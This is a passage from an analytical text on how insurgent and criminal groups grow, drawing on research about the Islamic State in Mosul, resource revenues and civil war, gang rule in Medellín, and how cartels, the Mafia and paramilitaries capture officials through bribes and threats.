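The attack on Mosul began on 6 June 2014. An early estimate cited by Knights put the attacking force at 500 to 800 men in about 150 vehicles, and cells already in the city joined them. On paper, Iraq had close to 25,000 soldiers and police there. A Reuters investigation later that year reported that the true number was at best 10,000, partly because officers were collecting the pay of men who never turned up. Even 10,000 would have been more than twelve times the upper estimate of the attacking force, not counting the local fighters who helped it, whose number is unknown.

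The army had been losing its hold on Mosul. Brett McGurk, a senior American diplomat, told Congress that the city looked normal by day but the Islamic State controlled the streets at night. Assassinations had weakened the security forces, and many Sunni residents saw the army as a hostile Shia force, so they had little reason to warn it of attacks.

On 9 June a huge truck bomb broke a police position in western Mosul. Senior commanders left that night, and many of their men fled when they heard that the commanders had gone. The group used Twitter to threaten anyone who resisted, and it promised safety to members of the security forces who registered with it and repented. By 10 June it held the city. It captured large numbers of army vehicles and soon used them against Kurdish forces.

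Knights concludes that the group was a military power mostly because its enemies were weak and unprepared. Whiteside gives more credit to its planning and military skill. The two explanations overlap, since the group had spent years creating some of that weakness. But it did not cause the army's absenteeism or the generals' departure. With its soldiers and commanders in place, the army would probably have held out much longer, as Kurdish forces did in Kirkuk that month.

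### The caliphate and its loss

On 29 June 2014 the group declared a caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, with Baghdadi as its ruler, and shortened its name to the Islamic State. At its height it controlled roughly 100,000 square kilometres of Iraq and Syria, home to about eight million people. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that it had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters.

The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, in London, estimated the Islamic State's 2014 income at about $1 billion to $1.9 billion. The group taxed residents and trade, sold oil and emptied banks. It also took a share of the salaries that Baghdad was still paying to government employees in occupied areas, which Johnston and colleagues think may have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Stopping the salaries would have hurt the employees and helped the group claim that Baghdad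 had abandoned Sunnis.

Most of this income depended on territory, which the group now had to defend. It had grown by making surprise attacks and withdrawing from stronger forces, but as caliph, Baghdadi could not easily give up his cities. Convoys and oil facilities were easy targets once the United States and its allies began bombing in August 2014. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 after a nine-month battle, and a Kurdish-led force captured Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, that October. Baghuz, its last village in Syria, fell in March 2019. Baghdadi killed himself during an American raid seven months later.

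The political scientist Mohammed Hafez argued in CTC Sentinel (2017) that the group had brought about its own defeat through brutality and an inability to compromise, as it had in 2007. Brutality made it many enemies, but they could not defeat it without outside help. In October 2014 it massacred about 600 members of the Albu Nimr, an Anbar tribe that had resisted it. The Awakening had succeeded with American troops nearby, but the later revolts had no comparable support.

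A field study summarised in CTC Sentinel (2018) found that the Islamic State, after losing its territory, had not necessarily lost the allegiance of people who wanted a Sunni Arab homeland and rule by Islamic law. The group returned to ambushes, bombings and extortion, and in 2025 United Nations monitors estimated that it had up to 3,000 fighters in Iraq and Syria. Its affiliates in Africa had become more active than the original organisation.

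In early 2026 the group held no city in either country, but thousands of its members were still detained. Kurdish-led forces had been guarding many of them in north-east Syria. When Syrian government forces advanced into the area that January, the United States moved thousands of the prisoners to Iraq to prevent another mass escape.

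## How revenue and weak states help armed groups grow

The Islamic State extorted money in Mosul for years before it took the city, while the Iraqi government was too weak to stop it. Most of the other groups also had a good income and a weak opponent. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these two conditions by comparing large numbers of countries, towns and villages, including many where no armed group took hold.

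### Two explanations of civil war

*Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) estimated the chance that a civil war would start in each five-year period between 1960 and 1999, using data on 161 countries and 79 civil wars. It counted an internal conflict as a civil war if combat killed at least 1,000 people a year and both sides suffered a real share of the deaths.

They began from the idea that people with grievances are common and rebellions are rare. What distinguishes the places that have rebellions, in their view, is opportunity, and above all the chance to pay for an army. Their measure of that chance was a country's exports of primary commodities, which are raw materials such as oil and coffee, as a share of its national income. With everything else about a country at its average, their estimates come to roughly

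$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 18.9x - 29.4x^2 - 4.3$$

where $p$ is the probability that a civil war starts within five years and $x$ is the export share. A country with no such exports has a risk of about 1 percent. At the average share of 16 percent the risk is 11.5 percent, and it peaks at about 22 percent when raw materials make up a third of national income. Beyond that the squared term pulls the risk down again. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that a government as rich in resources as Saudi Arabia's can afford to make rebellion hopeless.

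The paper also considers how much a recruit gives up by joining, one measure of which is the share of boys in secondary school. If that share is ten percentage points above average, the risk of civil war falls from 11.5 to 8.6 percent. As an example of rebels weighing up their earnings, the paper cites the Russian civil war, in which soldiers, most of them peasants, deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they could earn far more at harvest time. Inequality and a lack of political rights added little to the predictions.

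In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) give the most weight to state weakness in explaining civil war. They found 127 civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, counting those that killed at least 1,000 people in total. Their main estimates exclude 13 wars against colonial rule. They describe insurgency as a military technique that communists, nationalists and drug traffickers can all use. Rebels nearly always start out much weaker than the government, which could easily destroy them if it knew who and where they were. Their survival therefore depends on whether the police and the administration reach into the countryside.

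| Difference between otherwise typical countries | Chance of a civil war starting within ten years |
|---|---|
| Income per head of $9,505, $1,995 or $573 | 1%, 11% or 18% |
| No mountains, or about half mountainous | 6.5% or 13.2% |
| 1.4 million people, or 56.3 million | 6.4% or 16.4% |
| Not an oil exporter, or an oil exporter | 10% or 21% |

Income per head, measured in 1985 dollars, has the most consistent effect on the odds of war. A country with $1,000 less per head has 41 percent greater odds of war in any given year. Ethnically diverse countries were no more likely to have wars than others at the same income, and democracies were no safer than dictatorships. Fearon and Laitin explain this by noting that 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can, under the right conditions, keep a war going for years, so the average level of discontent in a population may not matter much.

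The finding about grievances is less secure than the finding about income because both studies measured economic inequality between individuals, which can miss inequality between ethnic groups. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) mapped where ethnic groups live and how wealthy those areas are. In very unequal societies, groups much richer or much poorer than the national average fought more often than groups close to the average.

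### Why poverty fits both explanations

Poor countries have more civil wars in both studies, but the researchers disagree about why. Collier and Hoeffler think recruits cost less where young men earn little. Fearon and Laitin accept that this plays some part, but they mostly see low income as a sign that the government has few police, few roads and badly run armed forces.

They tried to test whether poor countries have more wars because recruits are cheap or because the state is weak. If cheap recruits were the main reason, the share of young men in the population or the number of boys in school should predict wars better than income does, but both predicted them worse. But Collier and Hoeffler found that schooling did slightly better than income in their data. I doubt either test could settle the question, since rich countries nearly always have more boys in school, and running schools also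 takes a capable state.

The essay *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* objects that studies of this kind claim to be about weak states but measure things like income and country size. Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, measured the state a little more directly, using investors' ratings of the risk that a government would break its contracts or seize their property. Oil producers scored worse than other countries with the same income. His explanation is that a government living on oil money has less reason to build a competent administration throughout its territory. If so, oil could make war more likely even if rebels never earned anything from it. But foreign investors' ratings are weak evidence of whether a government can police its remote areas.

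The same paper casts serious doubt on Collier and Hoeffler's result on exports. Missing data had forced them to drop 27 of their 79 wars. When Fearon analysed the data year by year instead of in five-year blocks, he recovered 16 of these wars, and commodity exports no longer helped much to predict where wars would start. The export figures also mostly captured oil and cash crops. They left out illegal drugs and diamonds, even though newspapers quoted Collier as saying that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend." Fearon still thinks that better-funded rebels probably do make war more likely.

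Both studies predict the start of a war rather than the growth of a group, but the two overlap because a rebellion enters the data only once it has become deadly. Collier and Hoeffler date Colombia's war from 1984, when the FARC had already existed for almost two decades, so part of what they call an outbreak is a small group becoming a large one. Neither study helps much in explaining the PCC or the Sicilian Mafia, which had no interest in fighting a civil war.

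### What makes a resource lootable

Armed groups can profit from some resources much more easily than from others. According to Fearon, making large profits from oil or coffee requires control of a national system of production or distribution, which rebels don't have. Alluvial diamonds, which lie in river gravel, need no such system, because people can dig them with shovels and a courier can carry a season's output across a border in his pocket. Like coca, they are therefore easy to loot, especially if buyers don't ask where they came from.

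Ross (2004), in *What Do We Know about Natural Resources and Civil War?*, reviewed 14 statistical studies and many case studies. He concluded that oil makes civil wars more likely to start, especially separatist ones. He found that gemstones and drugs do not make wars more likely to start but do make existing ones last longer, and that legal crops have no apparent link with war. The FARC fits the finding on drugs, since it had been fighting for more than a decade before coca reached its territory.

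Lujala (2010), in *The Spoils of Nature*, found that wars lasted twice as long when the area of fighting contained resources. For oil and gas this was true even if nobody was producing any, so income from sales cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the prospect of future wealth also keeps people fighting. She also found that oil on land raised the risk of war but oil at sea did not. This counts against Fearon's view that oil leads to war by weakening government institutions, because easy oil money should weaken them wherever the wells are. Contrary to Ross, countries producing alluvial diamonds had a 40 percent higher risk of war starting, according to a summary of Lujala's results.

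### Coffee and oil prices in Colombia

An unmeasured difference between countries could always explain the results of comparing them. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, instead compared more than 950 municipalities within Colombia from 1988 to 2005. World coffee and oil prices changed for reasons that had little to do with the fighting in any one town, so if violence changed more in the towns that produced these goods when prices moved, the price was a likely cause.

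Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality in Colombia had 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more deaths than other places. Wages and working hours fell more in the coffee towns too. Higher oil prices, by contrast, increased violence. The price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14 percent in oil-producing municipalities.

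In a draft of the paper, Dube and Vargas (2008) explain the contrast with a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. Workers choose between an ordinary job and an armed group that steals part of everyone's output. People keep joining until theft pays no better than work, which happens when

$$\frac{S(L_s)}{L_s} = \frac{1}{(r/w)K + L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of workers, $L_s$ is the number who join the armed group, and $S$ is the share of output they steal. $K$ is capital, such as machinery and wells, $r$ is the return on it, and $w$ is the wage. Each extra member adds less to the total stolen, so the left side falls as the group grows. Only the ratio $r/w$ changes with prices. Coffee needs many workers, so a higher coffee price raises wages relative to the return on capital, and the armed group shrinks. Oil needs few workers and a lot of capital, so a higher oil price gives the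 group more to steal without giving its members a better alternative.

Among six other exports, higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco came with less violence, while higher prices for coal and gold came with more. Satellite images showed no sign that ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca.

Both of Collier and Hoeffler's mechanisms therefore seem to be real, at least in Colombia. But the estimates compare producing towns with other towns, so they don't measure how much prices changed the war as a whole. If oil had been cheaper, an attack on an oil town might have happened somewhere else.

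Much of the oil money also reached armed groups through local governments. Oil-producing towns received royalties, and their budgets grew after a 1991 reform, so there was more to steal. Armed groups could get this money only where a town had a working government with a budget. In one case reported in the 2008 draft, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

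### Stationary bandits in eastern Congo

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits from stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. But if he settles down and keeps others out, he does better by taking a regular share, since people who expect to keep the rest will produce more. He then has a reason to protect them and settle their quarrels. Olson thought the first states might have begun this way.

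Sánchez de la Sierra's *On the Origins of the State* (2018) tested this in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas to rebels, militias and its own soldiers. His team visited 650 places and reconstructed a yearly history of each since 1995, including who had been in charge and what they taxed (VoxEU, *On the origins of the state*).

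Coltan, one of the two main minerals there, is an ore used in electronics. It is bulky, so a miner can't hide a day's output. In 2000 its price jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram, partly because Sony was about to release a new games console. Armed groups settled at the coltan mines, mostly those near airports, from which traders could fly the ore out. The groups set up illegal customs posts and protected the miners.

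Gold is so valuable for its weight that a miner can hide it in his clothes. An early research note, Sánchez de la Sierra's *Bandits or States?*, reported that a higher gold price did not make armed groups more likely to attack or stay in villages with gold. A later paper found armed groups instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money. Because the groups could not tax the gold, they sold work permits and taxed households and market stalls, and they built up administrations and courts to do it.

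How easily a resource can be looted depends partly on who is looting it. Gold is easy to smuggle and therefore hard to tax, which pushed armed groups into doing more of what governments do. In villages that depended on coltan, armed groups instead dismantled their courts and tax offices when the price rose, presumably because the customs post at the mine brought in more money for less work.

One of these groups, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It took a census, collected a monthly tax from adults and had its own courts and anthem. It charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

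Sánchez de la Sierra found that households became better off under a stationary bandit from a local militia or the Congolese army, but not under one from an outside group. The comparison is with having no stationary bandit, in a region where the alternative might be a roving one, so it doesn't show that villagers would prefer either kind of bandit to a decent government. The finding suggests that an armed group can start with force and money and gain some popular support later.

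### Does easy money ruin discipline?

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that being rich can harm a rebel group. Commanders can't tell which recruits believe in the cause. A group with money can offer immediate rewards, which attract opportunists. Recruits who join a poor group for rewards promised after victory are more likely to be committed. Opportunists are harder to control, and they rob and abuse civilians, who then have good reason to help the government.

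Weinstein contrasted the National Resistance Army in Uganda with Renamo in Mozambique. The National Resistance Army began its war in 1981 with a few dozen men and little outside help, punished soldiers who mistreated villagers, and took the capital in 1986. Renamo, funded by white-ruled Rhodesia and later South Africa, became notorious for massacres. Weinstein also compared branches of Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, and found worse discipline in a valley where the group taxed coca. This comparison is more convincing because the branches shared an ideology and a leader.

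The Medellín cartel fits Weinstein's argument well. It was rich from the start, and several of its members helped hunt down Escobar after he turned on his partners. The FARC stayed united through decades of coca income, but this is also consistent with the argument because it had built its organisation while it was poor, and Weinstein thinks a group's early habits tend to last.

The Islamic State is harder for Weinstein to explain. It had a large income in Anbar within a few years of its founding, but its low pay gave opportunists little reason to join. Its fighters were disciplined and still murdered civilians, because their commanders ordered them to. Wealth can attract opportunists, as Weinstein argued, but how leaders pay their members seems to matter at least as much as how much money they have.

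### Ungoverned space

Several researchers think that armed groups do better in countries with corrupt police than in countries with no police at all. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists and criminals would gather in "ungoverned spaces," places with no effective government. The statistical link between weak states and war seems to support this worry, but "weak" covers both kinds of country and everything in between.

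Al-Qaeda found a weak state more useful than a collapsed one, according to Ken Menkhaus and Jacob Shapiro's *Non-state Actors and Failed States* (2010), which draws on captured al-Qaeda documents. The group sent men to Somalia in the early 1990s, just after the government there had collapsed. Moving people and supplies was expensive, clan leaders wanted payment, foreigners were conspicuous, and the men could trust hardly anyone to protect them. Kenya suited al-Qaeda much better because it had banks, telephones, an international airport and officials who took bribes. It also had a recognised government, so the United States couldn't simply send in troops. An al-Qaeda cell in Kenya helped to bomb the American embassy in Nairobi in 1998. Stewart Patrick reached a similar conclusion about criminals in *Weak Links* (2011).

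Most of the seven groups fit this criticism. Mexican cartels need ports and roads, and the Islamic State took a share of salaries that the Iraqi government was still paying. Nassau was closer to an ungoverned space, but it sheltered pirates for only about two years.

The criticism applies best to outsiders and to people with goods to export. A local movement already has relatives, clan ties and knowledge of the country. Al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, came to control much of southern Somalia when the country had almost no government. State collapse also removes the army that would otherwise hunt such a group. Armed groups can probably make the most money in a working economy with unreliable policing, but a group that wants to hold territory may gain more from a collapse.

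### Gang rule in Medellín after Escobar

A capable state does not necessarily displace gangs. Medellín has a capable government and plenty of police, but hundreds of street gangs, known as *combos*, have outlasted both Escobar and Don Berna. In many poor and middle-income neighbourhoods they settle disputes, punish thieves and charge residents a fee for security.

Blattman, Duncan, Lessing and colleagues studied Medellín's gangs in *Gang Rule* (2021). In 1987 the city had redrawn its internal boundaries, which left some blocks closer than their neighbours to the offices that handle security and disputes. Three decades later, gangs governed more on the blocks closer to those offices. The difference was largest where gangs could make the most money selling drugs.

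Gang leaders said in interviews that they sell drugs, and police who come to deal with a burglary or a fight may discover the dealing. Keeping the neighbourhood orderly and its residents loyal gives people fewer reasons to call the police, which is more useful to a gang the closer the police are. Leaders have an interest in describing themselves as keepers of order, but the pattern across the boundaries supports their account.

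*State-building on the Margin* (2022) describes an experiment that the same researchers ran with the city. The city chose 80 neighbourhoods where it was weak and, in half of them, increased its civilian street staff about tenfold for two years. The staff offered social services and help with disputes. Residents' opinion of the government improved where it had been relatively strong before the experiment, but not where it had been weakest and struggled to deliver what it promised. The gangs kept their position in both kinds of neighbourhood.

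These results come from one city, and they reflect the effects of offices and social workers more than arrests. In the countryside, police returned to every municipality after 2002 as part of the campaign that drove the FARC back. A guerrilla army can't share a town with the police as a drug gang can. So state presence can weaken one kind of group and give another a reason to govern more, and counting new police stations or offices would not show which effect they had.

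### Money that needs no popular support

An armed group can get rich without being popular if it can raise its money from a few people. Foreign sponsors are the extreme case, because a group they fund needs no money from the local population. Emigrants are another source. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that after five years of peace, a country with the largest emigrant community in their data is six times as likely to return to war as one with the smallest. A group can also sell its services to the powerful, as mafiosi did when Sicilian landowners wanted help against peasant leagues after the drought of 1893.

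A few armed men in the right place can collect money from kidnapping, extortion of large companies, stolen oil, looted town budgets, or a bulky mineral that has to pass through one airport. In Mosul, contractors and a phone company couldn't easily move their business elsewhere, so it hardly mattered what they thought of the people they were paying.

Living off thousands of small producers is harder for an armed group. Coca farmers can sell to another buyer, gold miners can hide what they find, and any of them can inform the army. A group that depends on them usually has to offer something in return, which is why the FARC protected coca growers from dishonest buyers. Coca and gold can fund a larger organisation, but providing such services also draws it into governing.

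Fear can replace much of the local goodwill an armed group would otherwise need. Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels need villagers' silence, not their affection, and that rebels who know a village well can identify and punish informers. But this works only while villagers believe that nobody can protect them. In Anbar, the Islamic State's predecessor lost its hold over the tribes once they had American troops beside them, although it was still collecting plenty of money.

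## How criminal groups capture officials

Threats work on officials as well as on villagers, and criminal groups usually combine them with money. In June 2002 the FARC told 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors to resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. León Valencia, a former guerrilla turned political analyst, called the threats "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic."

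The FARC wanted those mayors gone, but traffickers and mafiosi more often want officials to stay in their jobs and do favours. A group has captured an official once it can count on him for those favours.

### Silver or lead as a calculation

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model the choice such an official faces. He earns a salary $w$. A group offers him a bribe $b$ for a favour and threatens a punishment $p$ if he refuses. Doing the favour costs him $c$, which covers his conscience, the trouble of keeping it secret and the risk of getting caught. He accepts if

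$$w + b - c \geq w - p$$

which simplifies to $b \geq c - p$. Every unit of threat therefore takes one unit off the bribe.

Suppose an official's salary is 100 and he would count doing a favour for a criminal group as a loss of 40. Without a threat, the group has to pay him 40, which leaves him with 100, as if nobody had approached him. If the group can credibly threaten a punishment he would count as a loss of 30, a bribe of 10 is enough, because he ends up with 70 whether he accepts (100 + 10 − 40) or refuses (100 − 30).

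The group could threaten 40 and pay nothing, but some officials will refuse anyway, out of honesty or because someone is watching them. The group then has to carry out its threat, which is expensive and risky. Say that three officials in four are able to accept, and that inflicting a punishment of size $p$ costs the group $0.05p^2$. Its average cost for each official it approaches is

$$0.75(40 - p) + 0.25(0.05p^2)$$

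which is lowest when $p$ is 30.

| | Bribe only | Bribe and threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | 40 | 10 |
| What the official ends up with | 100 | 70 |
| Group's average cost per official approached | 30 | 18.75 |
| Smallest favour worth buying | 40 | 25 |

Threats therefore make corruption more common as well as cheaper, because the group can now afford to buy favours worth only 25. Threats also work best where most officials give in, because the group seldom has to carry them out. If only half the officials in this example could accept a bribe, the best threat would fall to 10 and the bribe would rise to 30.

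Threats also affect who wants the job. If they cut the value of a post from 100 to 70, people who could earn 80 elsewhere will no longer take it. In the model, this keeps out able people whether they are honest or corrupt, because both would end up with 70. If officials could bargain for slightly more than the minimum bribe, the honest ones would do worse than the corrupt and would have more reason to leave. Higher salaries would help, but Dal Bó and colleagues point out that they might have to be very high to make up for the danger of murder. Less able officials may also run weaker police forces, which makes threats easier to carry out and drives away more good candidates, so a country can get stuck with poor officials and weak police.

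There is some evidence for this effect on candidates. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, cite studies that found politicians in Italian areas under criminal control tended to have poorer earning prospects outside politics. But in their own data, murders before elections had only modest effects on the age and experience of Sicilian members of parliament, and none on their education.

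### Two uses of violence against the state

Lessing's *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* distinguishes violent lobbying, which is meant to change government policy, from violent corruption, in which a group threatens law enforcers while negotiating bribes with them. Escobar's campaign against extradition was violent lobbying. A change in the law helps every trafficker, including those who took no risks to get it, so cartels at war with one another have little reason to fight for one. A threat that lowers the bribe a particular policeman demands mostly benefits the cartel that makes it. Lessing considers violent corruption more common.

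Lessing (2017), in *Bribes and bullets*, uses this idea to explain why some crackdowns lead cartels to attack the state. When a government orders its police to pursue traffickers harder, officers willing to look away can demand larger bribes. Cartels use threats and killings to try to bring the price back down. Lessing expects this where corruption is widespread and the state punishes cartels about equally whether or not they use violence.

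Conditional repression changes the second of these circumstances. If killing a policeman brings far more punishment than smuggling does, threats become more expensive to carry out. Doubling that expense in the example above would cut the best threat from 30 to 15.

Lessing compares Mexico, where violence between cartels and the state rose tenfold during a military crackdown, with Brazil, where it fell by two-thirds. Calderón had promised a "war without quarter" against all the cartels, according to InSight Crime. Rio de Janeiro's government turned from trying to eradicate the drug trade to reducing violence, and Lessing argues in his working paper *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying* that this led the city's gangs to adopt more peaceful strategies. The comparison fits his theory, but it covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. For example, Mexico's cartels were already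 fighting one another with private militias when the army arrived.

One objection to conditional repression is that it leaves quiet groups in place. In the example, doubling the cost of threats also raises the bribe from 10 to 25, so the official is safer and better paid but still does the favour. The Cali traffickers avoided open war while the Colombian state concentrated on the Medellín cartel, and by 1994 they were reportedly financing a presidential campaign. The PCC expanded abroad during the relative calm after its 2006 attacks.

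Part of this objection can be answered, because a government can punish violent groups more severely without being lenient towards the rest. Colombia, for example, began arresting the Cali leaders less than two years after Escobar's death. But police and prosecutors have limited time, so focusing on the most violent group leaves less for its rivals. Conditional repression is also hard to carry out, because several police forces have to apply the same rule and a minister who promises to go easier on peaceful traffickers will look as if they have bribed him. The policy probably protects officials' lives well but does little to stop traffickers from bribing them.

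### Political murders before Italian elections

Mafiosi delivered votes to the Christian Democrats for decades and killed people who campaigned for the other side. Alesina and colleagues listed 452 people outside the Mafia whom it murdered between 1945 and 2013, and counted the politicians, party workers and trade unionists among them as political victims. The Mafia killed about 0.7 political victims in an average year, and roughly one more than usual in the year before a national election. Murders of judges, police and business owners did not rise significantly in those years. The list includes only about fifty political murders over 69 years, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

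Homicide records for all of Italy show a similar pattern over a much longer period. Between 1887 and 2012, the homicide rate in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, the regions with the strongest criminal organisations, rose by about 1.5 per 100,000 people before national elections, compared with the rest of the country. It did not rise in this way under Fascism, when elections did not decide who governed. Under proportional voting, violence increased most when the national contest was close. When Italy elected most of its parliament from single-member districts, from 1994 to 2004, violence increased most in provinces with many marginal seats.

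Alesina and colleagues explain the murders as a signal. Candidates don't know how dangerous a criminal group is, and a strong group can show them by committing violence that a weaker one could not sustain. The candidates it opposes then campaign less, and those who win do less against it in office.

Votes moved in the direction the Mafia wanted, away from the left. One additional political murder in a town before an election reduced the left's share of the vote there by about 2.4 percentage points. In May 1947, days after the left had won Sicily's regional election, gunmen fired on a Labour Day parade at Portella della Ginestra and killed eleven people. Alesina and colleagues attribute the massacre to the Mafia. The left's share fell from 30.4 percent in the regional election to 20.9 percent in the national election a year later. Much of this fall may have had other causes, since the Cold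 War had begun and the two elections were for different parliaments. But the left's losses were larger in towns closer to Portella, by about three points for every hundred kilometres.

The researchers also searched 8,833 speeches by Sicilian members of the national parliament. Members talked more about the Mafia after most of its murders but less after political ones. The drop was largest on the left, whose politicians were the most likely next victims. How often politicians mention the Mafia is only a rough measure of how much they fight it, but a politician who is afraid to mention it probably won't do much against it.

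The timing is different in local politics. Daniele and Dipoppa (2017), in *Mafia, elections and violence against politicians*, found that attacks on Italian local politicians increased in the weeks after elections, when new officeholders were starting their terms. Alesina and colleagues suggest that criminals know national parties' positions in advance, but not what a small local list will do in office. By 2014 three-quarters of Italy's local politicians belonged to such lists. Trejo and Ley found that attacks on mayors and candidates in Mexico clustered around local elections, and cartels there seem to have cared more about who won.

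### How Colombian paramilitaries delivered votes

Colombia's paramilitary armies united in 1997 as the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC) and entered national politics a few years later. In 2001, AUC commanders met politicians at Santa Fé de Ralito and signed a secret document calling for the "refounding of the country."

*The Monopoly of Violence*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, compares support for new parties in the quarter of municipalities that had suffered the most paramilitary attacks per head with support in the rest. These parties were outside the Liberals, the Conservatives and the left, and many had links to the AUC. In the 2002 and 2006 Senate elections, their vote share rose about 16 percentage points more in the heavily attacked municipalities, or 8 to 12 points more after allowing for differences such as poverty, coca and earlier political leanings. There was no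 comparable effect where guerrillas were strong.

Voters in these areas may simply have moved towards politicians who opposed the guerrillas, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have proved a cause. But there is plenty of testimony about coercion. In San Onofre, on the Caribbean coast, a resident said a commander known as Cadena put the names of the town's councillors in a bag and drew two. Cadena said he would kill those two, and other people chosen at random, if his candidate lost. Elsewhere paramilitaries collected people's identity cards and voted in their place. A former official of the DAS, the intelligence agency, told prosecutors he had written a program that used confidential voter lists to produce fake ballots.

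Senators who drew more of their votes from paramilitary areas were also more likely to be arrested later for illegal links with the AUC. By May 2009, courts and prosecutors had convicted, had detained or were investigating almost a third of Colombia's legislators.

In office, these senators were more likely to support two clauses in the 2005 paramilitary demobilisation law that reduced sentences and ruled out extradition. They also tended to vote to let President Uribe run again. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a president who gains from such votes has less reason to remove the people delivering them, and they find that paramilitaries were more likely to remain where they had helped him most. They found no direct evidence of a formal alliance, and Uribe later extradited 14 of the AUC's leaders.

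The same bargain would have been much harder for the FARC, because a president can share power in a province with an armed group that supports his policies but cannot trust one that wants to replace him. The paramilitaries came closer than Escobar ever did to choosing Colombia's lawmakers, partly because they did not want to overthrow the government.

### Genaro García Luna

García Luna, the Sinaloa cartel's best-known protector, led Mexico's Federal Investigative Agency from 2001 to 2005 and was then Calderón's secretary of public security until 2012, which put him in charge of the Federal Police. At the time, American officials praised him as an ally against the cartels, according to CBS News' *Mexico's ex-security chief sentenced*.

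*Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes how the cartel paid millions of dollars in bribes, which increased as it grew. In return, federal police guarded its members, let them wear police uniforms and badges, and helped unload cocaine from planes at Mexico City's airport. They also leaked information about investigations and rival traffickers, which the cartel used to plan attacks. Former cartel members testified that they handed over cash at a car wash in Guadalajara and at a French restaurant opposite the American embassy.

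A New York jury convicted García Luna in February 2023, and in October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 460 months in prison and a $2 million fine. The judge also found that García Luna had tried to bribe other inmates to testify falsely. The Jersey Evening Post's *Mexico's ex-security chief jailed for 38 years in US* reported that he says he is innocent and blames false information from criminals and the Mexican government. Former traffickers who testify for prosecutors often hope for shorter sentences, so readers should treat their accounts with some caution. But in December 2026 three appeal judges rejected his lawyers' objections to the evidence and upheld the conviction, according to Diario Amanecer's *EE.UU. confirma sentencia contra García Luna* (2026). His lawyers can still ask a higher court to review the conviction.

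The case complicates Lessing's picture of Mexico. Calderón publicly declared war on every cartel, but part of his police force was helping one of them against its competitors. How hard the police hit the Sinaloa cartel depended at least partly on what it paid. The prosecutors' account shows that the cartel bought García Luna's help, but it contains no evidence that the cartel got him appointed. His case therefore does not meet the offices test, even though he held one of the most powerful posts in the country.

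### From one officer to control of appointments

A trafficking group can start by paying one policeman to ignore one shipment. The second favour is easier to get because the group can now threaten to expose him. But his superiors may transfer him, and his colleagues may still arrest the traffickers, so the group has reason to pay the commander who assigns the patrols. Unlike a patrolman, a commander can also warn the group about investigations and order raids on its competitors.

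A group that pays a commander loses his protection if he loses his job. This happened to Mexican traffickers when opposition governors replaced the police chiefs the traffickers had been paying. A group that has a say in appointments is better protected. In 2000 the paramilitary leader Héctor Buitrago called together all the candidates for governor and mayor in his part of Colombia's eastern plains. He traded his support for senior posts in local government, public contracts and a share of municipal money. A group with this much influence can easily go on to choose the candidates itself, and legislators who owe their seats to an armed group can also help it with the law.

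Groups don't always move up in this order. Colombia's paramilitaries controlled territory before they controlled votes, and in Sicily politicians often approached the Mafia first. Most traffickers probably never corrupt anyone above the local commander, because he can give them all they need.

### What has reversed capture

Officials outside a criminal group's control were mainly responsible for removing the people it had captured. In Colombia, the Supreme Court led the investigations of legislators, and the 1991 constitution had made it hard for presidents and politicians to choose its judges. Investigators were also lucky that in 2006 the government obtained the computer of a commander known as Jorge 40. Its files listed more than 500 murders and many of his links to politicians. García Luna faced trial only in another country, at least seven years after he had left office. In Sicily, the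 maxi-trial depended on magistrates whom the Mafia could not bribe, although it could kill them.

Dal Bó and colleagues show that legal immunity for politicians reduces capture where courts are weak, because it protects honest officials from criminals who threaten them with false accusations. Where courts work well, immunity mainly protects corrupt politicians. Until 1993, Italian prosecutors needed parliament's permission to proceed against its members. In the last decade of that rule, they investigated eleven parliamentarians as active members of criminal organisations, all of them Christian Democrats or allies.

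Under a 1991 decree, Italy's national government can dissolve a town council that the mafia has infiltrated. It has used this power more than 250 times in Campania, Calabria and Sicily. *Neutralizing the Tentacles of Organized Crime* (Baraldi, Papagni and Stimolo, 2022) compared towns with and without a dissolution between 2010 and 2019. Violence against politicians fell in towns where the council was dissolved and stayed lower for two rounds of elections. It also fell in neighbouring towns. However, the drop in attacks does not establish that the clans lost influence, because they may have gone back to paying councillors instead of threatening them.

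## Why governments recognise growing groups late

Officials who take bribes from a criminal group have a reason to play down the threat it poses. But governments have also dismissed groups that had not bribed any government officials, as the United States did with the Islamic State.

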